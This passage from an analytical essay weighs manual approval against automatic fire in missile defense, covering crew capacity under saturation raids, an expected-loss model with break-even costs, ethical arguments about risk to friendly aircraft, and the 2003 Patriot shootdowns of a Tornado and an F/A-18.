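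An attacker can use decoys to inexpensively increase the number of tracks a crew must examine. Suppose real missiles arrive at random every ten seconds on average, each can wait 45 seconds, and the crew loses 14 percent of them. If the attacker adds decoys at the same rate, tracks appear every five seconds on average. A crew that cannot tell which to examine first then loses half the real missiles, more than three times as many as before, although the attacker has fired no more of them. In automatic mode, the same decoys would draw interceptors, so manual approval shifts the strain from the interceptor supply to the crew's time.

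Huang and Zhu (2021), in *RADAMS*, study the same tactic in cybersecurity, where an intruder sets off a flood of false alerts so that operators miss the real one. They call this an informational denial-of-service attack. Their software learns which alerts to make less noticeable, and in their simulations it cut the risk by as much as 20 percent. That helps, but such a flood would remain a serious problem.

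### Experiments on operator capacity

The arithmetic uses a fixed 20 seconds per track, however many tracks are on the operator's screen. Experiments suggest that people slow down and make more mistakes before they reach that theoretical limit.

An experiment with 42 U.S. Navy personnel used a task fairly close to the air defender's job. Each person monitored 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent targets, while also handling secondary tasks of varying difficulty. The missiles were largely autonomous, so the operator changed their plans rather than steering them. With 16 missiles, people did significantly worse on three measures of performance and had a poorer grasp of the situation. Air traffic controllers show a similar decline when they manage 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11.

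In the Navy experiment, performance dropped sharply once operators were busy about 70 percent of the time. If that threshold carried over to air defense, two operators who each take 20 seconds per decision would reach it when a new track arrived every 14 seconds, although on paper they can handle one every ten. The threshold may not carry over exactly, because the operators in the experiment were redirecting their own side's missiles to new targets, which is different from judging whether an unidentified aircraft is hostile.

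Much of the lost capacity comes from operators not noticing when something needs their attention. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) predicted how many drones one person could control, with and without counting the time drones spend waiting for attention. Counting the waits cut the predicted number by up to 67 percent, and the main cause was loss of situation awareness. Even in a highly automated system that called on the operator only for exceptions, the predicted number fell by 36 percent.

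That last result matters for automatic mode, where the crew also manages by exception. An overloaded crew may not notice a bad shot in time to veto it, and the system then fires on a friendly aircraft. The limits on human attention are therefore an argument against manual approval, but they also make automatic mode under nominal human supervision less safe than it looks.

How many objects one person can supervise depends on the task. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* found that one experienced operator could efficiently supervise up to 15 drones when the job was to monitor their condition. The same researchers then ran a separate study with ten experienced operators to find the number for someone who also manages the mission and the payload. A figure like 15 is therefore a poor guide to how many tracks an air defender can handle, because each track requires a consequential judgment.

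The U.S. military built a laboratory task that is more like the air defender's job. St. John, Kobus and Morrison (2003), in *DARPA Augmented Cognition Technical Integration Experiment (TIE)*, describe the Warship Commander Task, a version of naval air warfare simple enough for undergraduates to learn. Aircraft appear in twelve waves over 15 minutes, with 6, 12, 18 or 24 in a wave. At 24 per wave, one appears about every three seconds on average. The player checks each aircraft, warns it if the rules of engagement require that, and fires if necessary. Between a third and two thirds of the tracks are potential threats, and in some runs the player also has to memorize spoken information. The experiment used the task to test 20 physiological measures of mental effort, such as pupil size and heartbeat, and 11 of them detected changes in the load.

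In *Workload-dependent hemispheric asymmetries during the emotion-cognition interaction*, Lingelbach, Gado and colleagues (2023) changed the task's setting to an airport threatened by drones. Eighteen volunteers watched a simulated radar screen. For each object, they first requested a registration code and, if there was none, a camera image. They labeled birds harmless, and warned and then repelled unregistered drones that came too close. They earned points for repelling a drone within ten seconds.

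Each trial lasted a minute and contained either 12 objects, 6 of them unregistered drones, or 36 objects, 17 of them unregistered drones. Volunteers were slower and less accurate with 36. The team mainly studied brain activity while emotional speech played in the background, and the volunteers were not air defenders. Still, the fall in accuracy points to a gap in the queueing model, whose operator misses deadlines under pressure but judges every track as well as before.

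A sudden increase in the number of threats may impair performance more than the number alone would. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colors. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewer had to name its color. When the number changed by two or four from one clip to the next, accuracy showed no clear pattern. When it jumped by eight, people did worse than those who had already been watching the larger number, and when it dropped by eight they did better. Several described the big increases as stressful or panic-inducing. Air-defense crews often go from a nearly empty screen to a full one within a minute, so capacity measured under a steady load may overstate what they can handle at the start of a raid. However, naming the color of a missing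 drone is much simpler than deciding whether to fire.

Research on counter-drone crews contains more design advice than capacity figures. In *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems*, Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere (2026) draw on trials of several manufacturers' equipment. They write that operators in high-risk cases may have only a few tens of seconds to detect, classify, escalate and respond, and they recommend testing systems with tens of tracks on the screen at once. They list distrust of automation and excessive checking of ambiguous alerts among the human causes of delay. If they are right, a crew that switches to manual control because it distrusts the computer will probably take longer over each decision than a crew that routinely works manually. In the salvo of twelve, taking 30 seconds per decision instead of 20 would cut the number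 of approvals from six to four.

None of these experiments measured how many shots trained air defenders could approve when working with realistic tracks. The evidence suggests that performance suffers beyond roughly one to two dozen objects, but the tasks tested were easier than air defense.

### Recent raids and the number of crews

Real attacks may or may not reach these limits, but they have grown. According to *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day*, from the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, Ukraine's forces destroyed more than 8,000 Russian drones and missiles in October 2026. In September and October 2022 combined, they shot down about 220 Shahed drones, the propeller-driven type that Russia first got from Iran.

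*Ukraine races to field faster interceptors as Russia hammers its energy grid* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a raid that October in which Russia launched 167 missiles and drones in one night, 77 of them jet-powered drones. The raid hit one of Kyiv's main power plants and left 600,000 people without power.

Ukraine's raids on Russia have been even larger, at least by Moscow's count. Russia reported 660 drones over 12 of its regions, occupied Crimea and two seas on one night in June, according to the Associated Press' *Ukraine unleashes one of its heaviest drone bombardments of Russia* (2026). By the end of October the record was 1,254, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Ukraine unleashes record drone barrage on Russia, damages Crimea bridge*. In mid-November, ABC News' *Ukraine fires 1,336 drones into Russia in one of war's largest attacks* (2026) reported a new record of 1,336 drones.

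Raids of this size may never demand decisions faster than people can make them. Spread evenly over an eight-hour night, 167 missiles and drones would come to one every three minutes for the whole of Ukraine, and two operators taking 20 seconds per decision could keep up. The 1,336 drones in the record raid would come to one every 22 seconds, which the same two operators could also handle if every drone were slow enough for the decision to wait. In reality many crews shared the work. *Ukraine launches record drone barrage on Russia, Moscow says 1,336 drones intercepted* (Bishnu J, 2026) reports that the drones were over 16 Russian regions, an average of about 84 per region.

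A crew working manually has a good chance against even a concentrated attack by slow drones. Suppose all 84 of one region's drones came at a single crew within ten minutes, one every seven seconds. The two operators would fall behind, and when the last drone appeared they would still have about 24 to decide on, which would take another four minutes. A slow drone detected at 20 km leaves nearly six minutes for a decision, so the crew would decide on every one in time.

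Much of Ukraine's defense against Shaheds adds decision makers along with weapons, because each additional mobile fire team brings its own people. Livingstone reports that the country built an economical defense around these teams and cheap interceptor drones, and that the drones accounted for more than 70 percent of Shahed downings over Kyiv in February 2026. Human decisions are much more likely to be the bottleneck in a system like Patriot, where a few people at consoles control many launchers.

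The objection seems right for slow drones spread across many crews, where the case for automatic fire is weak, but it is less convincing for other kinds of attack.

Jet-powered drones are one reason. Ukrainian officials put their top speed at 600 km/h, according to Livingstone, more than three times that of the older Geran-2, Russia's version of the Shahed. With detection at 20 km and the same minimum range and interceptor speed as before, operators would have about 100 seconds to deal with a jet drone at top speed, instead of 350. Two operators could then decide on ten drones in a simultaneous attack, instead of 34. If all 84 drones in the ten-minute attack were that fast, at least 14 would get past without a decision. Radar may also detect the drones closer than 20 km. UNITED24 Media gives a tracking range of 10 to 35 km, depending on the target, for one of the radar types Ukraine uses.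 With detection at 10 km, two operators would have about 40 seconds, enough for four decisions.

Mixed raids are harder still, because slow drones can occupy the crew when the missiles arrive. If 34 slow drones and 12 subsonic missiles appeared together, operators who started with the drones would decide on all 34 but reach none of the missiles in time. If they started with the missiles, they would approve shots at six in the first minute, then decide on 28 of the drones. Ranking the tracks by deadline is clearly better, and computers are good at it, but no ranking would let the crew approve shots at more than six of the missiles.

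Adding crews helps only if they divide the tracks between them. For example, four ships with two operators each might face 24 subsonic missiles that all of them can see. If each crew takes a different six, they decide on all 24. If the crews cannot see one another's decisions and all start with the six most urgent missiles, they decide on only those six, and the other 18 get no decision.

Operation Epic Fury was the American campaign against Iran in 2026. In the opinion article *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, the defense analyst Laird argues that the coalition's national air defenses in the Gulf operated side by side, each with its own picture of the sky, and that batteries fired at targets others were already engaging. He thinks Iran designed its salvos partly to overwhelm defenders who were individually competent but uncoordinated. He doesn't say how many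 missiles came in each raid, how long the raids lasted or how many crews faced them, so we can't tell from his account whether anyone ran out of time to decide.

It does describe a heavy drain on interceptors, at rates that industry could not easily sustain. Ukraine is also short of interceptors. Livingstone describes air-defense missiles as costly and in short supply around the world, and UNITED24 Media compares a $5 million Patriot interceptor with the $100,000 Shahed it might have to shoot down. Unless its criteria excluded drones, an automatic mode could fire such interceptors at every drone in a raid and soon have none left for ballistic missiles. In a long war, a crew that declines some of the shots the computer recommends may be saving missiles that the defense will need the next night.

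## When manual control lowers total losses and when it raises them

Premise 3 is that the leakers added by manual control do more harm than the mistaken engagements it avoids would. We can test this for any given raid by calculating the expected loss, which is the average loss if the same raid happened many times.

Count every loss in leakers. Each leaker costs 1, and a mistaken engagement costs *C*. If *C* is 10, shooting down a friendly aircraft is as bad as letting ten missiles through. The other inputs are:

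- *F* and *H*, the numbers of friendly and hostile tracks;
- *fa* and *fm*, the chances that the battery fires on a given friendly track in automatic mode (after any vetoes by the crew) and under manual control;
- *m*, the chance that a threat survives an engagement;
- *d*, the share of hostile tracks that the crew decides on in time under manual control.

In automatic mode the battery engages every threat. Under manual control, it stops a threat only if the crew approves the shot in time and the shot then works, which has a probability of *d*(1 − *m*). So:

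**automatic loss = F·fa·C + H·m**

**manual loss = F·fm·C + H·[1 − d(1 − m)]**

Take an invented raid with four friendly tracks. Automatic mode fires on 5 percent of friendly tracks and a manual crew on 2 percent, and one engaged threat in five survives. With *C* set at 1, the losses are:

| Attack | Automatic loss | Manual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 6 threats, crew decides on all | 0.20 + 1.20 = 1.40 | 0.08 + 1.20 = 1.28 |
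| 12 threats, crew decides on half | 0.20 + 2.40 = 2.60 | 0.08 + 7.20 = 7.28 |

Manual control leads to slightly lower losses than automation when there are six threats, because the crew can engage all of them and makes fewer mistakes. It leads to far higher losses when there are twelve, because the crew can engage only six, as in the earlier salvo of sea-skimmers.

A *C* of 1 is very low, since most people would rather let one drone through than shoot down their own pilot. Setting the two losses equal gives the value of *C* at which the modes tie:

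**break-even C = H(1 − d)(1 − m) / [F(fa − fm)]**

In a raid of twelve threats, manual control would let through 4.8 more missiles and avoid 0.12 mistaken engagements, a ratio of 40 to 1. Over 25 such raids, it would save three friendly aircraft and let through 120 more missiles. A commander who chooses manual control for this raid is in effect treating the loss of one aircraft as worse than 40 leakers.

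### How each input changes the answer

The next table starts from the twelve-threat raid and changes one thing at a time. Manual control is better only when *C* is above the figure in the second column.

| Change | Break-even *C* |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| Crew decides on 9 of the 12 threats | 20 |
| Crew decides on all 12 | 0 |
| 24 threats, and the crew still decides on only 6 | 120 |
| Half of the engaged threats survive | 25 |
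| 40 friendly tracks instead of 4 | 4 |
| Automatic mode fires on 10 percent of friendly tracks | 15 |
| Crew never fires on a friendly track | 24 |
| Crew fires on friendly tracks as often as automatic mode does | None; automatic is always better |

In this example, the crew's speed matters more than its judgment. If the crew could make three more decisions, the break-even value of *C* would fall by half. If it instead never fired on a friendly aircraft, manual control would still lower total losses only when *C* was above 24. The case for automatic fire is weaker when interceptors are less likely to hit, because the crew loses less by failing to shoot.

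The battery can also hold its fire, in which case all twelve missiles get through and it makes no mistaken engagements. The total loss is then 12 whatever the value of *C*. In the twelve-threat raid, automatic mode is best when *C* is below 40, manual control is best between 40 and 60, and holding fire is best above 60. If a mistaken engagement is as bad as 1,000 leakers, manual control is therefore also worse than holding fire in this raid, because the crew has a 2 percent chance of mistakenly engaging each friendly track, and the expected harm would outweigh the benefit of the missiles it shot down.

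Manual control is the best choice in that middle range only because the crew judges better than the computer. Suppose instead that the crew approves every shot the computer recommends but reaches only half the tracks. It then fires on 2.5 percent of friendly tracks, half the rate in automatic mode, without catching any of the computer's errors. It also fails to fire on half the missiles the computer would have engaged. Its losses are halfway between those of automatic mode and those of holding fire, so one of those two is always at least as good.

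A crew can also wrongly refuse to fire at a real threat. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) tabulates the outcomes when an operator and a machine can each forbid an attack. The weapon hits a protected object only if both wrongly judge it unprotected, but a real target is spared if either wrongly judges it protected. If a manual crew wrongly refused one real threat in ten, it would let through about half a missile more than automatic mode even in the six-threat raid, and the break-even *C* there would rise from 0 to 4.

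### When nearly everything in the sky is friendly

In the 30 days of the 2003 Iraq campaign, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to one. It estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a tiny error rate could produce a shootdown. Iraq flew almost no planes. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon testing director, said in *patriot plane postmortem* (2003) that "almost by definition any aircraft up there was either ours or British".

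By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft. That is 18 percent of engagements but only about one in every 20,000 sorties. The first figure is much larger because there were so few real missiles to shoot at.

The proportion of friendly tracks can change within a day. The next table uses the same error rates, with *C* set at 10 and the crew able to decide on up to six threats. It also gives the share of automatic mode's targets that would be friendly.

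| Situation | Friendly tracks | Threats | Automatic loss | Manual loss | Automatic targets that are friendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft returning, small attack | 20 | 6 | 11.2 | 5.2 | 14% |
| Sky nearly empty, large attack | 1 | 12 | 2.9 | 7.4 | 0.4% |
| Aircraft returning, large attack | 20 | 12 | 12.4 | 11.2 | 8% |

The computer is equally accurate in all three rows, but losses under manual control are less than half those under automatic mode in the first row and more than twice those in the second. In the third, the two modes have nearly equal losses, and if crews held fire, losses would be 12. A standing order to use one mode all day would be wrong for part of the day. Switching modes at set times also has a weakness, because an enemy who learns that crews go manual while aircraft are returning has a reason to attack then.

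The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq, and it recommended more operator control. That makes sense for a month with nine missiles, when a crew would seldom have faced several at once. The Board also expected future wars to be harder and to involve missiles and aircraft at the same time. Those conditions are closer to the last row of the table, where the benefit of more control is much less certain.

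The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study for the U.S. Congress, similarly argues that when one side controls the air, an unidentified aircraft picked at random is probably friendly, so its failure to answer a radio query is weak grounds for firing. Defenders of an aircraft carrier, however, have to treat an ambiguous target as potentially hostile until it proves friendly. In the model, a leaker that hits a carrier does so much harm that *C*, measured in such leakers, is small.

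The same study contains a sketch of how total casualties change as measures against friendly fire become stricter. The total falls at first, then rises once further restrictions cause more casualties from enemy fire than they prevent from friendly fire. The sketch has no numbers, so it can't show where the turning point lies. The model suggests the turning point moves with the size of the raid and the number of friendly aircraft.

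Planners can miss this tradeoff if they treat the two dangers separately. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a crew's lack of trust in the automation as a hazard in a ballistic missile scenario, and attacks on non-hostile objects in a ship-defense scenario. Requiring a person to approve every shot could look like a clear improvement in the ship-defense analysis while making the hazard in the missile scenario worse.

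### What one mistake and one leaker cost

The largest uncertainty is often *C*. If only deaths count, *C* is the average number of people killed by a mistaken engagement divided by the average number killed by a leaker. For an airliner with 200 people aboard, *C* is 40 if each leaker kills five people and 200 if each kills one. If the leakers are drones that hit empty ground, no number of them would kill as many people as shooting down the airliner.

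In military cases, by contrast, an attack that gets through can kill more people than mistaken shootdowns. The two Patriot shootdowns in 2003 killed three aircrew in total, while the undetected drone at Port Shuaiba killed six soldiers. Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026) describes the strike as the deadliest attack on American troops in the war with Iran.

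Some mistaken engagements kill nobody, as when Kuwaiti air defenses shot down three American F-15E fighters in March 2026 (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). One of the pilots ejected and was flying over Iran about a month later when a missile shot him down again, according to CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down*.

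Counting only deaths leaves out much of the harm from friendly fire, though. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that an aircraft lost to friendly fire can no longer fight the enemy, and that being shot at by one's own side damages morale and cooperation more than similar enemy fire does. It also lists hesitation and loss of initiative among the effects. If a fighter lost this way would have shot down five drones that week, *C* should include those five drones.

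An average *C* can also mislead when the friendly tracks differ. Suppose one of the four is an airliner, with a *C* of 200, and the others are fighters, each with a *C* of 5. If manual control cuts the chance of firing on each by 3 percentage points, it avoids an expected loss of 6.45, which is more than the 4.8 extra leakers it lets through. But if the computer rarely mistakes airliners for missiles, and manual control cuts the chance of firing on the airliner by only 0.3 points, it avoids an expected loss of just 1.05. A commander would need a separate error rate for airliners to know which mode is better.

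Leakers differ just as much, and one that destroys the battery's radar leads to many more. Suppose each leaker has a 5 percent chance of destroying the radar. After the twelve-missile raid, the battery would have lost its radar 11 percent of the time in automatic mode and 31 percent of the time under manual control. If another 60 missiles arrived in small raids before the radar was replaced, a battery with a working radar would stop 48 of them, and one without would stop none. Counting these later raids adds about nine to the expected number of extra leakers under manual control and raises the break-even *C* from 40 to about 118.

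### Interceptors and shots that come too late

A shortage of interceptors favors manual control. If the battery will run out before the attacks end, automatic mode doesn't reduce the total number of leakers, and each shot at a false track means 0.8 fewer later intercepts. Hawley reports that in 2003 a Patriot battery detected a nonexistent ballistic missile, an error investigators later traced to electromagnetic interference. If automatic mode took six shots at false tracks that a manual crew would have refused, it would allow 4.8 more leakers than manual control. If resupply is reliable, those six shots waste money but don't add leakers.

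A limit on fire-control channels can have a similar effect. If the battery could engage only six of the twelve missiles in either mode, 7.2 missiles would get through on average in both modes, and manual control would be better at any positive *C*.

However, the formula uses the same *m* for both modes, which makes manual control look better than it is when slow approval leaves no time for a second shot. In the earlier sea-skimmer salvo, with a 70 percent chance of success per shot, manual control let through about 5.9 more missiles than automatic mode. With the friendly tracks and error rates used here, the break-even *C* for that salvo would be 49.

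### Error rates that nobody knows well

Commanders seldom have good figures for such a formula. The Defense Science Board found that there was often too little data to determine exactly why the 2003 shootdowns happened, and its full report is classified. Even the success rate of interceptors can remain in dispute for years. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews a long public debate over conflicting findings from the Army's studies of the 1991 war and an analysis by two MIT scientists.

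The 5 percent error rate in the example could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Suppose automatic mode fired on one friendly track in 20,000, roughly the 2003 rate per sortie, and a manual crew fired on none. The break-even *C* in the twelve-threat raid would then be 24,000, and almost nobody would choose manual control for that raid.

But many of the 41,000 sorties may never have come near a Patriot battery or resembled a missile on its radar. An aircraft flying toward a battery during an attack could be in much more danger than the average suggests. People also took part in both shootdowns, so the figure doesn't measure automatic mode alone. An error rate is only useful for this comparison if it comes with a clear definition of a track, because counting each observation of an aircraft instead of each sortie would lower the rate further, probably to below one in a million.

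The same difficulty affects the model in Douer and Meyer's *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), which measures how much a human operator contributes to the outcome when people and automated weapons share decisions. The model assumes that the analyst knows the characteristics of both the operator and the automation, and that these stay constant. When the data are too limited to support these assumptions, Douer and Meyer recommend varying the inputs to see which conclusions still hold.

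Two results are fairly firm in this model. Manual control is no worse than automatic mode if the crew can decide on every threat in time and judges at least as well as the computer. If no friendly or civilian aircraft are within reach, automatic mode is no worse than manual control, provided false tracks don't use up interceptors that the battery will need. In other cases, the choice depends on numbers that commanders may have to guess.

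### Whether the two harms can be compared

Some people would reject the calculation because it treats killing one's own side or civilians as a loss that can be weighed against others. The Office of Technology Assessment called the relative importance of casualties from friendly fire and from hostile fire a "difficult policy question" and expected it to be hard to discuss calmly.

The strongest legal statement of this view is a German ruling. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Germany passed a law that let its armed forces shoot down an aircraft that someone intended to use as a weapon against people. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* held that doing so violated the right to life and human dignity if innocent people were on board, even if it would save more people on the ground.

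That case involved a deliberate attack on an aircraft known to be carrying innocent people, whereas a crew that shoots down an airliner by mistake believes it is firing at a missile. The ruling is a strong reason never to treat knowingly shooting down passengers as an option, but it doesn't directly settle how much risk of a mistake a state may accept.

An absolute ban on killing innocent people is difficult to apply to risk in general. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways of applying such a ban.

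- **Forbid any action with some chance of breaking the ban.** Almost every action has such a chance. In air defense, this would rule out manual control as well as automatic mode, since crews also make mistakes, and the battery could never fire.
- **Forbid only actions that are certain to break it.** Hardly anything is certain, so the ban would almost never apply.
- **Set a maximum acceptable risk.** With a limit of 3 percent, a crew could take either of two shots that each carry a 2 percent risk of killing an innocent person. Taking both carries a risk of almost 4 percent, so the crew could take either shot but not both.

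Huemer compares this with criminal justice. Any court system that convicts people will eventually convict someone innocent, so a ban on any such risk would abolish the courts.

An air-defense crew intends to destroy the object on its screen without being sure what it is. This is close to a case Huemer imagines, in which someone intentionally harms a person who may or may not be innocent. He uses the case to answer a possible defense of the ban, that it covers only intentional harm and so an honest mistake doesn't break it. His reply doesn't settle how sure the crew must be.

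Another possible reply is to apply the limit to each pilot's risk rather than to the chance that the battery hits somebody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes this proposal and two objections to it. The first is that the risks can still add up for one person. A pilot who faces a 0.1 percent risk on each of 100 flights has nearly a 10 percent chance of being shot down by the end. The second is that, under this rule, it is better to expose many people to a risk just below the limit than one person to a risk just above it, even if someone is then almost sure to die.

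The encyclopedia discusses the more workable approach of giving a violation a very large but finite weight. *In dubious battle* (Lazar, 2018) also argues that fixed limits on the probability of wrongful killing fail and that decision theory is more promising, even for people who reject the idea that only consequences matter. In air defense, people who think killing someone is much worse than failing to stop an enemy from doing so could set *C* at 100 or 1,000, and the calculation would still work. At those values, however, manual control with a 2 percent error rate is worse than holding fire in the twelve-threat raid, so a high *C* is a reason to demand much better identification or to keep friendly aircraft away.

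Part of the reluctance may come from how people feel about protective devices that cause harm. In *Safety First*, Koehler and Gershoff studied consumers who chose products with less overall protection to avoid a very small chance that the product itself would hurt them. The preference weakened when the harm came from an omission instead of an action, when people chose for someone else, and when they saw the risks in pictures. These were consumer choices, and a feeling that weakens in some conditions may still be justified. But a commander who thinks a shootdown is as bad as 100 leakers should check whether they would keep that figure after seeing both kinds of casualties side by side.

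A better objection concerns who bears the risk. The encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's principle that exposing people to a risk is acceptable only if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Exposing military pilots to friendly fire may meet that condition, since the battery that endangers them in the air also protects them on the ground. Suppose a pilot is flying during one raid in ten and on the defended base during the other nine. With the example's figures, automatic mode raises the pilot's average risk of being shot down by friendly fire by 0.3 percentage points per raid, but it also reduces the number of leakers in each raid on the base by 4.8. Even if every shootdown were fatal, automatic mode would make the pilot safer overall as long as each leaker had more than about a one in 1,400 chance of killing him on the ground.

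Airline passengers crossing the area get no such protection in return, so they have a much stronger complaint than the pilot, even if total expected deaths are the same. A government that wants to use automatic fire owes them closed airspace or a different route.

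## Attacks and accidents while automatic fire was held back

American commanders restricted Patriot's automatic fire twice during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, each time because a battery had just shot down a friendly aircraft. The first restriction contributed to the second shootdown. The second restriction could have let ballistic missiles through, but Iraq seems to have fired no more of them at places Patriot was defending. Missiles did hit an American frigate in 1987 and an Israeli corvette in 2006, while weapons that might have stopped them were not ready to fire.

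### The Tornado

According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot batteries in that war were there to stop ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft. They could still defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Early on March 23, a battery fired under that exception on a British Tornado returning to Kuwait from Iraq, killing both crew members.

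The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The Tornado had just begun its descent toward Ali Al Salem air base when a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. The crew had about a minute to decide. They interrogated the target by radio, got no answer and fired. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website, the Tornado was destroyed three minutes after it was classified as a missile.

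Several things had gone wrong before the crew had to decide. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were broad enough for a descending jet to meet. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. Its communications equipment was still coming from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion only by radio relay through a neighboring battery and lacked a wider picture of which aircraft were in the air.

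The inquiry calls this isolation "autonomous" operation, which is easy to mistake for automatic fire. In the British account, the crew launched the missile. Hawley traces both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode, but requiring human approval would not have saved the Tornado if the crew was ready to give it. A delay probably would have saved it, since the board concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews had learned to engage early and trust the system, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that CENTCOM found this crew had followed its procedures and rules.

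### Launchers on standby

Commanders responded with the half measure that Hawley describes, keeping batteries in automatic mode with their launchers on standby. The computer could then fire only after someone brought a launcher back to ready.

Crews had seen reasons for caution before the invasion began. Riggs, a Dallas television reporter embedded with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait, writes in *Blue On Blue* (2004) that nonexistent missiles kept appearing on its screens and that friendly aircraft sometimes appeared as missiles. Once, an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, threw open the door of the operations center and yelled at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs's team that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. According to an internal Army report that Riggs cites, a battery in Jordan had already had trouble with false tracks, but nobody had told the Patriot units supporting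 the Marines in Kuwait. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) describes a series of earlier operational tests in which the computer misclassified tracks, and says that this information was never included in operators' training.

Just after midnight on April 2, Lieutenant Nathan White was finishing a bombing mission over central Iraq in a Navy F/A-18. According to CENTCOM's account, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's command center, which designated its path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the fighting, also detected a missile and concluded that it was itself the target, and each unit's report made the others more confident that they were tracking a missile.

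Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. If the same interference affects several radars, they can all show a missile that isn't there, so the agreement among the three posts was weaker evidence than it looked.

The tactical director at the command center then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired. Riggs's sources say that two missiles launched before anyone could open a display that would have shown whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. The interceptor had its own seeker for the last part of the flight. Hawley explains that there was no ballistic missile for it to find, and it instead homed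 in on the jet flown by White, who was 30.

According to CENTCOM's summary, however, the command center ordered the launch. If the director meant to fire, then the standby rule worked as commanders wanted, because it gave people a second look, but they made the wrong decision. If Hawley is right, nobody had decided to fire. Like Hawley, Riggs's sources say that an order to ready the launchers set off an automatic launch. The battalion's data recorders were not working, so there may never be a definite answer.

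The standby rule changed what that order did:

| Setting | A false missile track appears | Someone orders the launchers to ready |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic mode, launchers ready | The system fires unless the crew stops it | No change; they are ready already |
| Automatic mode, launchers on standby | Nothing fires | The system fires unless the crew stops it |
| Semi-automatic mode, launchers on standby | Nothing fires | Nothing fires until someone approves the shot |

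The rule probably did not put White in more danger than ordinary automatic mode would have. In that mode the launchers would already have been ready, and the battery would have fired at the same false track sooner. But the rule created a new kind of mistake. An officer who is unsure about a track will naturally get the weapons ready while somebody checks it. Under the standby rule that precaution was the decision to fire, though it is harmless in semi-automatic mode.

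Switching to semi-automatic mode would have kept the two steps apart. It might not have saved White, because people at three posts believed the missile was real and someone might well have approved the shot. But the case of the other F/A-18 in White's flight suggests that it could have helped. According to Riggs, that jet also began to appear as a ballistic missile on the screens of a battery about 100 miles to the south. The crew had orders to launch, but their officers, who had more time because they were farther back, waited to look at the flight data and did not fire.

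An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because it believed there was enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging with hindsight, and CENTCOM eventually decided against discipline.

### After the second shootdown

The Air Force then required its approval for every Patriot shot, which in Hawley's view took the system out of the fight. He says Patriot crews launched no more missiles in the campaign and that "luckily" there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot.

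Other accounts describe a milder restriction. An article on the website Trench Art, summarizing the historian Benjamin Lambeth's book on the air war, says that commanders barred crews from putting their launchers in fully automatic modes and told pilots to use the unencrypted identification signal. A battery under that order could presumably still fire once its own crew approved, while under the order Hawley describes, the crew also had to reach the Air Force. Both orders may have existed, at different times or for different units. Riggs reports that one battery still had authority to shoot on April 3, after it lost contact with its command center.

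The coalition was lucky that Iraq never tested the order. If Patriot fired at nothing after April 2, all nine of its missile engagements came in the first two weeks of a 30-day campaign. At that pace, about ten more missiles would have threatened the defended areas in the remaining time. That estimate is probably too high, because the invasion was overrunning Iraq, where the missiles came from. But even a few more would have tested whether a battery could call the Air Force, get an answer and launch in time.

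One attack casts some doubt on his remark about luck. On April 7 a weapon struck the headquarters of an American brigade 18 miles south of Baghdad, killing two soldiers and two journalists and wounding 17 soldiers, according to *TOC back up after Iraqi missile hit* (Lowery, 2003), an Army news story. Lowery calls the weapon an enemy missile, but officers were much less sure that day. *Rocket Attack Hits Assault HQ, At Least Four Killed* (PBS, 2003) quotes a division spokesman who called it "some sort of a rocket" and says that other officers could not tell whether it was a rocket-propelled grenade or an artillery shell.

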